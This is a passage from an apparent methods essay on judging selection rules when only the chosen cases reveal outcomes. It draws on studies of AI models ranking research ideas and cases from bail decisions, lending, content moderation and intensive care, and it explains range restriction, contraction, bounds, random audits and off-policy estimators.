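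The AI ideas, however, had already been selected before any reviewer saw them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model write 4,000 ideas on each topic. About 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed, and the same model ranked these and passed on the best. In a second version, one author picked the ideas by hand. The 49 human experts each submitted just one idea. Random errors in the ranking can't have raised the reviewers' scores, because the reviewers judged the ideas separately, but a bias shared by the ranker and the reviewers could have. The team chose this ranker because it was good at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones (71.4% correct), so it probably gives high ranks to the kinds of ideas reviewers score highly. If both overrate certain kinds of ideas, the ranker will have filled the sample with them.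 That would be a weakness of judging ideas before they are carried out, and a larger pool of generated ideas would make it worse.

The reviewers' comments suggest another reason. Before execution, some reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Six AI ideas also lost an attractive feature during execution, when the researchers replaced expensive studies with human raters with automatic scoring, but leaving these six out doesn't change the result.

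The study provides much stronger evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group than about whether they can rank individual ideas. Overall scores before and after execution had a correlation of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and nearly 0.6 for human ideas. Noise in both rounds of reviews also pulls the measured correlation toward zero.

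### Agents that rank their own experiments

Most funders couldn't afford 100 hours of expert work per candidate. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) ran a larger test by using AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. The agent set a pass mark for each experiment, such as an improvement of more than 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would meet it. It then ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile it judged them to be.

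Other AI agents attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and got results for 412. Three AI auditors, who didn't see the forecasts or rankings, judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was. When a single agent proposed the experiments, a set of five cost about $15, including running them, so running every candidate was affordable.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 scored by a base rate that gave every experiment the pass rate observed on the other six papers. Kanke also gave the paper and the five descriptions to a fresh instance of the same model, without the agent's notes, its literature search or access to the code. The agent beat the fresh instance by only 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The average forecast of all six models, each reading only the paper and the descriptions,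 scored 0.179, better than the agents. The agents' extra research therefore had no measurable benefit for their forecasts. This may be partly because each description had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out the experiment, so it already contained most of what the proposing agent knew.

Beating the single base rate is also easier than it seems, because the agents chose their own pass marks and some were much stricter than others. Experiments proposed by GPT-6 Astra passed 20% of the time, and those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 passed 55%. Forecasting each model's own pass rate every time would have scored about 0.218, which removes nearly half of the agents' advantage over the single base rate. This comparison slightly favors the pass-rate forecast, since it uses pass rates from the same experiments. Even so, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251 on its own experiments, worse than the 0.206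 it would have scored by forecasting 29% every time.

Pass marks also make a poor definition of success. For one paper, four agents or teams tested the same claim, and in a later check all three reviewers read all four results as support for it. The three that had set their pass mark at 5 percentage points passed, but the one that had set it at 8 failed.

The results for choosing are weaker than those for forecasting. An agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. The fresh instance's first choice did about as well as the agent's. In 47% of cases, the agent's first choice was the experiment it had written first. The order of writing might reflect some judgment, but the agents tended to start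 with obvious follow-ups. If Kanke had compared the agents only with a random pick, they would have seemed better at ranking than the data support.

Even the advantage over a random pick is open to doubt, because the auditors judged value after seeing the results. They ranked experiments that passed above those that failed, mostly because the passing ones gave clearer evidence, and the agents' first choices passed more often than their last choices (47% against 29%). Agents and auditors may therefore agree partly because both favour safe experiments. When judged on whether they were sound, valuable and new, the first choices did no better than random ones. All of these judgments come from AI models, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. In a check with planted defects, the auditors caught eight out of ten and raised no false alarms, which suggests they can recognise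 unsound work but is little evidence that they can judge value.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

A research team can't tell from a ranking whether the best idea is worth running. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore had models predict how much each idea would change a program's score. Three AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions. The team asked for half of the changes to improve the program and half to make it worse while still looking reasonable. It then gave five models the original program, its score and the code change, and had them predict the new score. After the team removed failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 changes remained.

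The best predictor was Claude Opus 5.5, with an R² of 0.49, so its predictions and the actual changes share about half their variance. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. By the square-root rule, an R² of 0.49 means its top-ranked idea would deliver about 70% of the possible gain.

Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large changes. They fitted a line that gives the average prediction for each size of actual change. For Claude Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61, so an idea that improved the score by 2 units had an average prediction of about 1.2. This result is correct, but a research team choosing an idea needs the reverse, an estimate of the actual change given the prediction. The line for that estimate has a slope of R² divided by the reported slope.

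| Predictor | R² | Average prediction per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column is below 1 for every model, so the predictions were too extreme. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 unit, the average improvement was about 0.8. A team that relied on its predictions without adjusting them would, on average, get less improvement than it expected, even though the model underestimates the ideas that turn out best. Both can be true for the same reason that proposals worth 70 can receive marks averaging 70 while proposals marked 90 are worth less than 90. A perfectly calibrated predictor with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49 in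 the third column, so a slope below 1 there isn't evidence of a fault.

Some of the predictors' success comes from how the team built the pool. The team asked for good and bad ideas in equal numbers, which spread out the outcomes and made them easier to predict. In practice, research teams list only ideas that someone thought would help, so on such a list the same predictor would probably have a lower R² and capture less than 70% of the gain. The 82% should also be compared with a baseline of about 75%, which is how often someone would have been right by assuming that each idea moved the score in the direction its proposer intended. That baseline is higher than the results for GLM-5.3 (72%) and Kimi K3 (69%), though neither model knew what the proposer intended.

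The test rules out two other problems. Compared with other predictors rating the same ideas, a model was no more optimistic about its own ideas than about other models' ideas. And when two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 had nearly the same result, so the predictors were mostly judging the idea rather than the implementation. However, each idea ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half of the variance was predictable.

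### Tests on past results

A backtest is much faster. The evaluator sees old candidates with their known outcomes hidden and tries to predict those outcomes. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of published methods from public leaderboards. The task is to predict which method in each pair scored higher on a given benchmark. They trained a small language model on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the higher-scoring method in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

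These figures don't show that the small model can judge new ideas. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas out of the training data, but both sets cover the same years and often the same leaderboards. The model could therefore learn which types of method were winning at the time, which someone choosing among new ideas can't yet know. On a harder test of 705 pairs, drawn from papers from 2024 or later in fields other than language processing, the same model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so the small model's 16-point lead disappeared. Either the change of field or the change of period could explain this. Versions of the small model trained to reason before answering did a little better, and the best scored 49.1%.

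In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) split their data by date, training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and testing it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 1, 2024, the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Five human experts also voted on each of 45 of the test pairs. The model got 29 right, while the experts got 22, no better than chance. The difference is only seven pairs, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin, and a group made up of the best expert on each topic got 27.

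Experts are a weak standard for this kind of task. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, domain experts were correct about 20% of the time and leading AI models between 14% and 26%. An evaluator that matched the experts on that test would be wrong about most of the experiments.

The main danger in a backtest is leakage, which means that information about the outcome reaches the evaluator. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways it can happen to language models:

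- A model may know about events after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November, it supplied the correct date, though this could have been a good guess.
- A search limited to old pages can still reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
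- The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a test in 2025 includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have a known answer by 2025 if the answer is no. In one set of forecasting questions, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason.

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, but Wen and colleagues left none. Before training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time, so it can't have simply memorized the results. This is some evidence that leakage wasn't a big problem in their test, though training might still have taught the model to use partly memorized information. The cleanest check used ideas that had never appeared online, from a set of 35 that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas. The model was right on 63.6%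 of comparisons between these ideas, which is well below 77%, though the sample is small.

Even a backtest without leakage uses a selected sample of ideas, because researchers mostly publish a new method when it beats the old ones. Suppose one new method in five works and only those become papers. An evaluator that always prefers the new method would be right every time in a backtest, but only one time in five on all the ideas researchers try. Wen and colleagues partly address this by showing that their model is about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won. But neither their data nor the leaderboards include the ideas that failed and never became papers. Those are the ideas a funder most needs to recognise, and only a test that runs the candidates can show whether an evaluator recognises them.

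### What good choices are worth under a budget

In all of these tests, someone else decided what to run, so a bad prediction had no consequences for the evaluator. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests an evaluator on choices that affect its own results. An AI model works on one of eight research problems, such as training a small language model, for up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor. It decides which experiment to run, reads the results and decides on the next one. A second model, the same in every run, writes all the code, so differences in programming skill matter less. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions.

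The resulting compute multiplier is the number of processor hours the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needed. If the expert finishes with a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. This expresses the value of good choices in a unit a budget holder can use, since a multiplier of 2 saves as much time as a processor twice as fast.

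Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly between problems. The multiplier is relative to the best human attempt on each problem, which was probably a little lucky, so it would be higher against a typical expert. But the problems came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the fall wasn't statistically significant.

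The multiplier reflects both how a model chooses experiments and how it interprets the results. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which made it easier to mistake luck for progress.

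Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from these runs. Each model saw the earlier experiments in a run with their scores, and predicted the score of the next one. They measured the errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate the lowest possible error, they ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each. The results varied enough that even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and this limit, so their error is around 0.4. Without the repeated runs, nobody could say how much of that error was avoidable.

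TasteVal can't show what a model would have achieved with the experiments it didn't choose, because those experiments have no outcomes, just as a lender has no outcomes for the loans it refuses.

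## Judging decisions when only the chosen reveal outcomes

A judge deciding on bail faces the same problem as the lender, with more at stake. Shortly after an arrest, the judge either releases the defendant until trial or sends them to jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have turned up, because the court can observe this only for defendants who are released.

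Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, analysed 554,689 bail decisions from New York City. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The 26.4% who were detained have no outcomes. Selective labels like these are harder to deal with than records lost by accident, because the decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes are missing.

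### What the records leave out

The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records. This assumption is right on average if the judge's choice depended only on the records and on factors unrelated to the outcome. But judges also see how a defendant looks and behaves in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that the judge notices but the data omit. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records and 20 have the tattoo. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom eight miss a court date. Someone with only the records would estimate the whole group's risk at 10%. If half of the tattooed defendants would have missed court, the real figure is 18%, so a rule that released everyone in the group would do much worse than expected.

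Testing predictions on more released defendants can't reveal this mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates, and its predictions closely matched outcomes for a separate set of released defendants. But the algorithm had also learned from released defendants, so its predictions could have matched just as well even if every jailed defendant had a tattoo.

Complete records don't always solve the problem either. If every loan officer rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no repayment data on such people. The usual corrections give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but no accepted applicant has a recent bankruptcy. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova similarly argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail with selective labels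 even when the records contain everything relevant.

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 consumer credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those applicants defaulted. The paper reproduces an earlier correction for the missing outcomes and concludes that the data can't determine the thing the correction is meant to correct for. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites an earlier test by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumption behind reject inference holds only under narrow conditions.

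### Why a good score looks weak among the chosen

Suppose the funder's panel has no hidden information and the funder simply takes the proposals with the highest scores. The panel will still look worse than it is because the chosen proposals all have similar scores, which psychologists call range restriction.

If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5 in the full pool, the correlation among the chosen is as follows:

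| Share chosen, by score | Correlation among the chosen |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.18 |

If a panel's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes across all applications, the correlation among the top 10% would be only 0.23, so a funder that backs only those applications might wrongly conclude that its panel is nearly useless.

The standard correction compares the spread of scores in the pool with the spread among the chosen. If r is the correlation among the chosen, and U is the standard deviation of scores in the full pool divided by the standard deviation among the chosen, then:

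correlation in the full pool = r × U ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × U²)

For the top 10%, U is 2.43, and the formula turns 0.23 back into 0.5. It assumes that the average outcome rises in a straight line with the score, that outcomes vary equally around that line at every score, and that the funder chose on the score alone. The funder can't check the first two assumptions at scores where it has no outcomes.

The third assumption is often false, and the correction can then be badly wrong. Suppose the funder also interviews every applicant. The score and the interview rating are independent, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the funder takes the top 10% on their sum. Applicants with lower scores now get in only if they interviewed well, so the correlation between score and outcome among the chosen falls to 0.14. The formula raises it only to 0.19.

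The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the funder has outcomes for 50 chosen projects and finds a correlation of 0.23, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.48. After correction it runs from −0.12 to 0.80, so the panel could be anything from useless to excellent.

### Using the most lenient decision-maker

Some judges release more defendants than others, and this makes it possible to test a new rule without guessing any missing outcomes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described the method, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It has four steps:

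1. Check that cases reach the decision-makers more or less at random, so that their caseloads are alike. In New York City, a case goes to whichever judge is working at the time. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week.
2. Take all the cases of the most lenient decision-makers. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, so only 17.1% of the outcomes are missing.
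3. Rank the released defendants by the new rule's estimate of their risk, and remove the riskiest until the share still released equals that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Count the missed court dates among the defendants who remain, and compare the total with the stricter judges' total for the same number of cases.

The third step requires no guesswork because a jailed defendant can't skip court. Removing someone from the released group removes their known outcome from the count.

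The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of extra defendants in the algorithm's order would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. Using that order, judges could have achieved the same 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more. All the extra defendants jailed in the algorithm's order would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third of the extra defendants the judges jailed were in that group.

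The algorithm might look better than it is if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants from unrecorded signs, because they would have detained those people before the algorithm started. The defendants they released would then be safer than defendants with the same records whom stricter judges released. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the lenient judges' released defendants and used it to predict outcomes for those released by the stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model should have underestimated the risk, but its predictions were about right on average.

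Contraction can't evaluate the release of anyone the lenient judges jailed, so it can't test a rule that releases more than 82.9% of defendants. Even for a stricter rule, it tests a combination in which the lenient judges jail 17.1% of defendants and the algorithm chooses whom else to jail. Used alone, the algorithm might release some of that 17.1%, whose outcomes are unknown.

The method also needs enough cases and nearly random assignment. A judge with a small caseload can appear lenient because the defendants happened to be low-risk, which would make any rule tested on that caseload look better than it is. Combining many judges into one group, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A funder that sends each proposal to the panel for its subject can't use contraction across panels, because a lenient panel may simply receive better proposals.

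### How bad the missing outcomes could be

Contraction doesn't work for a lender that wants to accept people whom none of its officers would have accepted. The lender can still work out the best and worst possible results. Suppose a new rule would accept 500 past applicants. The lender gave loans to 350 of them under the old rule, and 30 defaulted. It rejected the other 150, so their outcomes are unknown.

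The new rule's failure rate is 6% (30 ÷ 500) if none of the 150 would have defaulted, and 36% (180 ÷ 500) if all of them would have. The only assumption about the rejected applicants is that each would either repay or default. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow these bounds. With ten times as many applicants and the same proportions, the range is still 6% to 36%.

The lender may not need the exact default rate to choose between the two rules. Suppose the old rule also accepted 500 people, the same 350 plus 150 whom the new rule would reject, and 40 of those 150 defaulted. The 350 people accepted under both rules don't affect the comparison, so the new rule is better if fewer than 40 of the 150 people only it would accept would default, or about 27%. The lender can then ask whether a default rate above 27% is plausible for these people, which is easier than estimating the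 rate itself.

Lenient decision-makers help here too. Suppose two judges receive similar caseloads of 100 defendants. One releases 83, of whom 12 miss court, so between 12 and 29 would have missed court if the judge had released all 100. The other releases 60, of whom 7 miss court, which gives a range of 7 to 47. The first range is narrower because fewer outcomes are missing. Chen, Li and Mao prove in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) that the most lenient decision-maker gives the tightest lower bound, provided the same person is the most lenient about every kind of case.

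Kleinberg and colleagues also used the lenient judges to test a more ambitious policy, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. When they estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, the policy cut missed court dates by 24.7% at the current release rate. They then assumed that every defendant the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court if released. The policy still cut missed court dates by about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original gain, because most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are known. The test still assumes that defendants jailed only by stricter judges would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

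Sometimes a new rule makes fewer mistakes than the current one whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lender's algorithm predicts default for a group of 100 applicants, but loan officers overrule it and lend to 70 of them, of whom only 10 default. The algorithm was wrong about 60 of these 70 applicants, while a new rule that predicts repayment for all 100 would have been wrong about 10. Even if all 30 of the other applicants would have defaulted, the new rule makes 40 mistakes and the algorithm 60. If any of the 30 would have repaid, the difference is larger.

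Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use the same idea to look for fairer or more accurate algorithms. They fill in each missing outcome with the current algorithm's own prediction, which makes that algorithm as hard to improve on as possible. If it can still be improved on, they show how to construct a single replacement that, whatever the missing outcomes are, makes fewer mistakes in each of two groups without widening the gap between their acceptance rates. The method needs some known outcomes of each type, such as defaults and repayments, for every kind of applicant, and Liu and colleagues haven't yet published an application to real data. A lender willing to assume that accepted and rejected applicants with matching records behave alike can estimate the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness directly.

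### Auditing rejected candidates

The lender can learn about the 150 rejected applicants by accepting some of them at random. Suppose it lends to 30 and nine default, a rate of 30%. It should then expect about 45 defaults among all 150. Adding the 30 defaults among the other 350 applicants the new rule selects gives a default rate of (30 + 45) ÷ 500, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 20%. Under the old rule, 70 of 500 borrowers defaulted, or 14%. The new rule looks slightly worse, but a random sample of 30 is too small to show whether it is.

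Most of the improvement over the original range of 6% to 36% comes from choosing at random. If the lender had picked the 30 by hand, it would know of 39 defaults and still be missing 120 outcomes. Without further assumptions, the failure rate could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. A random draw lets the lender use the 30 to estimate the other 120. The lender loses this advantage if loan officers can reject the worst-looking applicants after the draw, because the audit then covers only people the officers find acceptable.

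An audit here could cost the lender up to nine bad loans. A bail court would find an audit much harder to justify, since it would have to release defendants whom a judge wanted to jail. Research funders could justify one more easily. Funding a few proposals drawn at random from below the cut-off would take money from proposals they preferred, but would harm few other people.

The lender doesn't have to audit everyone with the same probability. Suppose 100 of the 150 applicants have moderate predicted risk and 50 have high predicted risk, and the lender is more worried about the second group. It audits 10 of the 100 and 20 of the 50. Two of the 10 default, and so do 10 of the 20. The raw default rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, which is too high because the audit has more than its share of high-risk applicants. To correct this, the lender counts each audited person as 1 ÷ (their probability of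 being audited) people. Each of the 10 stands for ten applicants and each of the 20 stands for two and a half:

estimated defaults = 2 × 10 + 10 × 2.5 = 45

That is again 30% of the 150. Weighting works only if everyone has some chance of an audit and the lender has recorded that chance. The same arithmetic can estimate the results of a whole policy from old decisions if the probabilities of those decisions are known.

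Pinterest uses weighted audits to check an AI model that screens content for low quality. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model passes some borderline items automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers see nearly everything the model sends them, but only a sample of what it passes. After Pinterest introduced the model, the share of borderline items passed without review rose from 20% to 42%, so the estimate of how much low-quality content the model passes depends heavily on the audit.

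Suppose reviewers find 900 bad items among those the model sends them, and an audit of one in 50 passed items finds two more. If every bad item counts equally, the model appears to have missed 2 out of 902, or 0.2%. But each audited item represents 50 passed items, so the two stand for about 100, and the estimated miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. A third bad item in the audit would have raised it to 14%, so the estimate can depend heavily on a few cases with large weights. Gao and colleagues cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but undercounts whatever the audit rarely samples.

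Pinterest's audits are easy to do because an item's quality doesn't depend on whether anyone reviews it. A reviewer can look at an unreviewed item later and record the missing outcome. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* uses a similar advantage in cryptocurrency trading, where the market price remains visible after a program turns down a trade. The later price only approximates the missing outcome, because the trade itself could have moved the price.

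### Assumptions between the extremes

Many organisations can't run an audit but do know something about the people they rejected. They can limit how different the known and unknown cases are, which gives a narrower range than the worst-case bounds without assuming that the two groups are the same. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with the odds of an outcome, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among people with the same records, the odds for the unknown cases can be at most Γ times higher or lower than for the known ones. If p is the failure rate of the known cases, the failure rate of the unknown cases must then lie between these values:

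lowest rate = p ÷ (p + Γ × (1 − p))

highest rate = Γ × p ÷ (1 − p + Γ × p)

The table applies this to the lender's new rule, treating all 500 applicants as if their records were the same. The known failure rate is 30 ÷ 350, or 8.6%.

| What the lender assumes or does | Failure rate of the new rule |
|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 6% to 36% |
| Assumes the rejected are no safer than the accepted | 8.6% to 36% |
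| Assumes the odds differ by a factor of at most 5 | 6.6% to 15.6% |
| Assumes the odds differ by a factor of at most 2 | 7.3% to 10.7% |
| Assumes the two groups are the same | 8.6% |
| Audits 30 of the 150 at random | 15% (roughly 11% to 20%) |

The known outcomes fit all these assumptions equally well, so the lender has to justify its choice of Γ in some other way. In the audit, the odds of default were 9 to 21, about 4.6 times the odds of 30 to 320 among the known cases. A lender that had assumed a factor of 2 would have had a narrow range that was probably wrong.

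Mansouri tested how much this choice matters on past loans with known outcomes. He hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that made the true factor 3, then compared three default-prediction models by their average error on the worst 5% of cases. With Γ set to 3, the method settled 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. Assuming no difference between hidden and known cases settled every comparison, but 16 of the 120 answers were wrong across this test and a similar one on the worst 10%.

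Estimates of a model's largest errors are especially sensitive to missing outcomes because those errors may be concentrated among rejected applicants. Mansouri also examined 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012, of which 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. On these loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest average error on the worst 5% of cases, but it had the largest when Mansouri extended the estimates to all applicants. The ranking can therefore reverse, but the result doesn't show which model is best. Nearly half of the applicants had recorded credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of them received a loan, so their estimated outcomes are extrapolations.

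If the lender can recover some of the missing outcomes, it can choose those that would narrow the range most. These are the cases where the outcome is uncertain and would greatly affect the model's error. In Mansouri's test on past loans, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed 61% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice. But this comparison understates the value of random audits because it counts only the outcomes they reveal, and the lender's audit of 30 was useful mainly for what it implied about the other 120. A lender can get some of both benefits by auditing the most informative cases with higher probability and weighting the results accordingly.

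### Asking experts what would have happened

In some cases no audit is possible because the decision can't be undone. After a cardiac arrest, doctors sometimes withdraw life support from a comatose patient they expect never to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients. Of these, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors limited treatment or another fatal condition intervened. For each of these 1,429 patients, three to five experts had read the case summary and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

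Shen and colleagues trained one model only on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, and trained others to also match the experts' estimates for the rest. The models scored almost the same on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that a patient who recovered gets a higher forecast than one who didn't. The first model scored 0.882, and the one that followed the experts most closely scored 0.884. But for the patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's forecasts differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by only 5.

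This agreement made the predictions much less accurate. On patients with known outcomes, the Brier score rose from 0.116 to 0.407 for the model that followed the experts most closely. Since 68% of these patients recovered, giving each of them a 68% chance would have scored 0.218. A version that followed the experts moderately was also slightly worse than this constant forecast, at 0.230.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable if the doctors' decisions reflected things that the model couldn't see. Suppose that, among patients with the same records, half continued treatment and 60% of that half recovered, while the experts give the other half a 10% chance of recovery. If the experts are right, the best forecast for a new patient with those records, whose treatment hasn't yet been decided, is 35%. That forecast will look too low for the first half and too high for the second, so testing it only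 on patients with known outcomes would penalise it even though it is correct for the new patient.

The experts may be wrong. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as informed opinion rather than as outcomes, and experts trained in the same tradition as the treating doctors could share any excessive pessimism. Agreement among several experts doesn't rule this out, just as two conference committees can make the same mistake. A useful check would be to have the experts also judge patients who continued treatment, without knowing the results. If the experts gave a 10% chance of recovery to patients who recovered 30% of the time, their estimates for the others would deserve less trust. Even good forecasts for patients who continued treatment would be limited evidence, though, because patients whose doctors stopped treatment may differ in ways that case summaries don't record.

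## Estimating a new selection rule from past decisions

The lender's weighted audit estimated how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. The same kind of weighting can estimate how well a new selection rule would have worked, if the old decisions were partly random. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, because they call a rule that chooses actions a "policy".

Suppose a funder runs many rounds. In each round, two proposals, A and B, reach the shortlist, and the funder picks one by weighted lottery. It records the winner, the winner's probability of being drawn (its propensity) and whether the project succeeded. The funder now wants to know how often funded projects would succeed if it used a new rule to pick from the shortlist.

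| Round | Funded | Propensity | Succeeded | New rule's pick | Weight | Forecast for new pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | Yes | A | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | No | B | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.25 | No | B | 4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | A | 0.50 | Yes | B | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | B | 0.50 | Yes | B | 2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | B | 0.25 | No | A | 0 | 0.2 |

The new rule picks the same project as the lottery only in rounds 1, 3 and 5, so the funder knows the outcome of the rule's pick only in those rounds. Two of the three projects succeeded, but a plain average of the matched rounds gives too much weight to projects that the lottery was more likely to pick.

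### Three estimates from one log

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each matched round 1 ÷ propensity times and every other round zero times. (If the new rule also involves chance, its own probability of making the pick replaces the 1.)

weighted estimate = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ number of rounds

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the estimate is (2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6, or 0.67. As in the lender's audit, the weights make up for the missing outcomes. Proposal B had a one-in-four chance of being selected in round 3, so over many repeats the round would have a weight of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1.

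A single estimate can still be far off. If the project in round 3 had succeeded, the estimate would have been 8 ÷ 6, a success rate of 133%. The self-normalised form prevents such results by dividing by the sum of the weights, which is 8 here rather than the expected 6:

self-normalised estimate = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

This gives 4 ÷ 8, or 0.50. The estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) study an alternative that subtracts a constant from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. They prove that in a large log, the best constant does at least as well as self-normalising. For very small logs, they still consider self-normalising a convenient default.

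The doubly robust estimator also uses a model that forecasts the outcome of each pick, ideally a model trained on other data. It starts from the forecasts for all six rounds and uses the matched rounds to correct them:

doubly robust estimate = average of (forecast + weight × (outcome − forecast))

The forecasts average 0.40. The corrections are 2 × (1 − 0.6), 4 × (0 − 0.3) and 2 × (1 − 0.7), which add up to 0.2. Averaged over the six rounds, they add about 0.03, so the estimate is 0.43. Six rounds are far too few to choose among 0.67, 0.50 and 0.43, but in a large log that meets the conditions below, all three methods would converge on the same value.

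*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) introduced this estimator for logged decisions, and it is now the usual first choice. For example, *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main method for evaluating marketing messages, alongside the self-normalised estimate.

### What the log must contain

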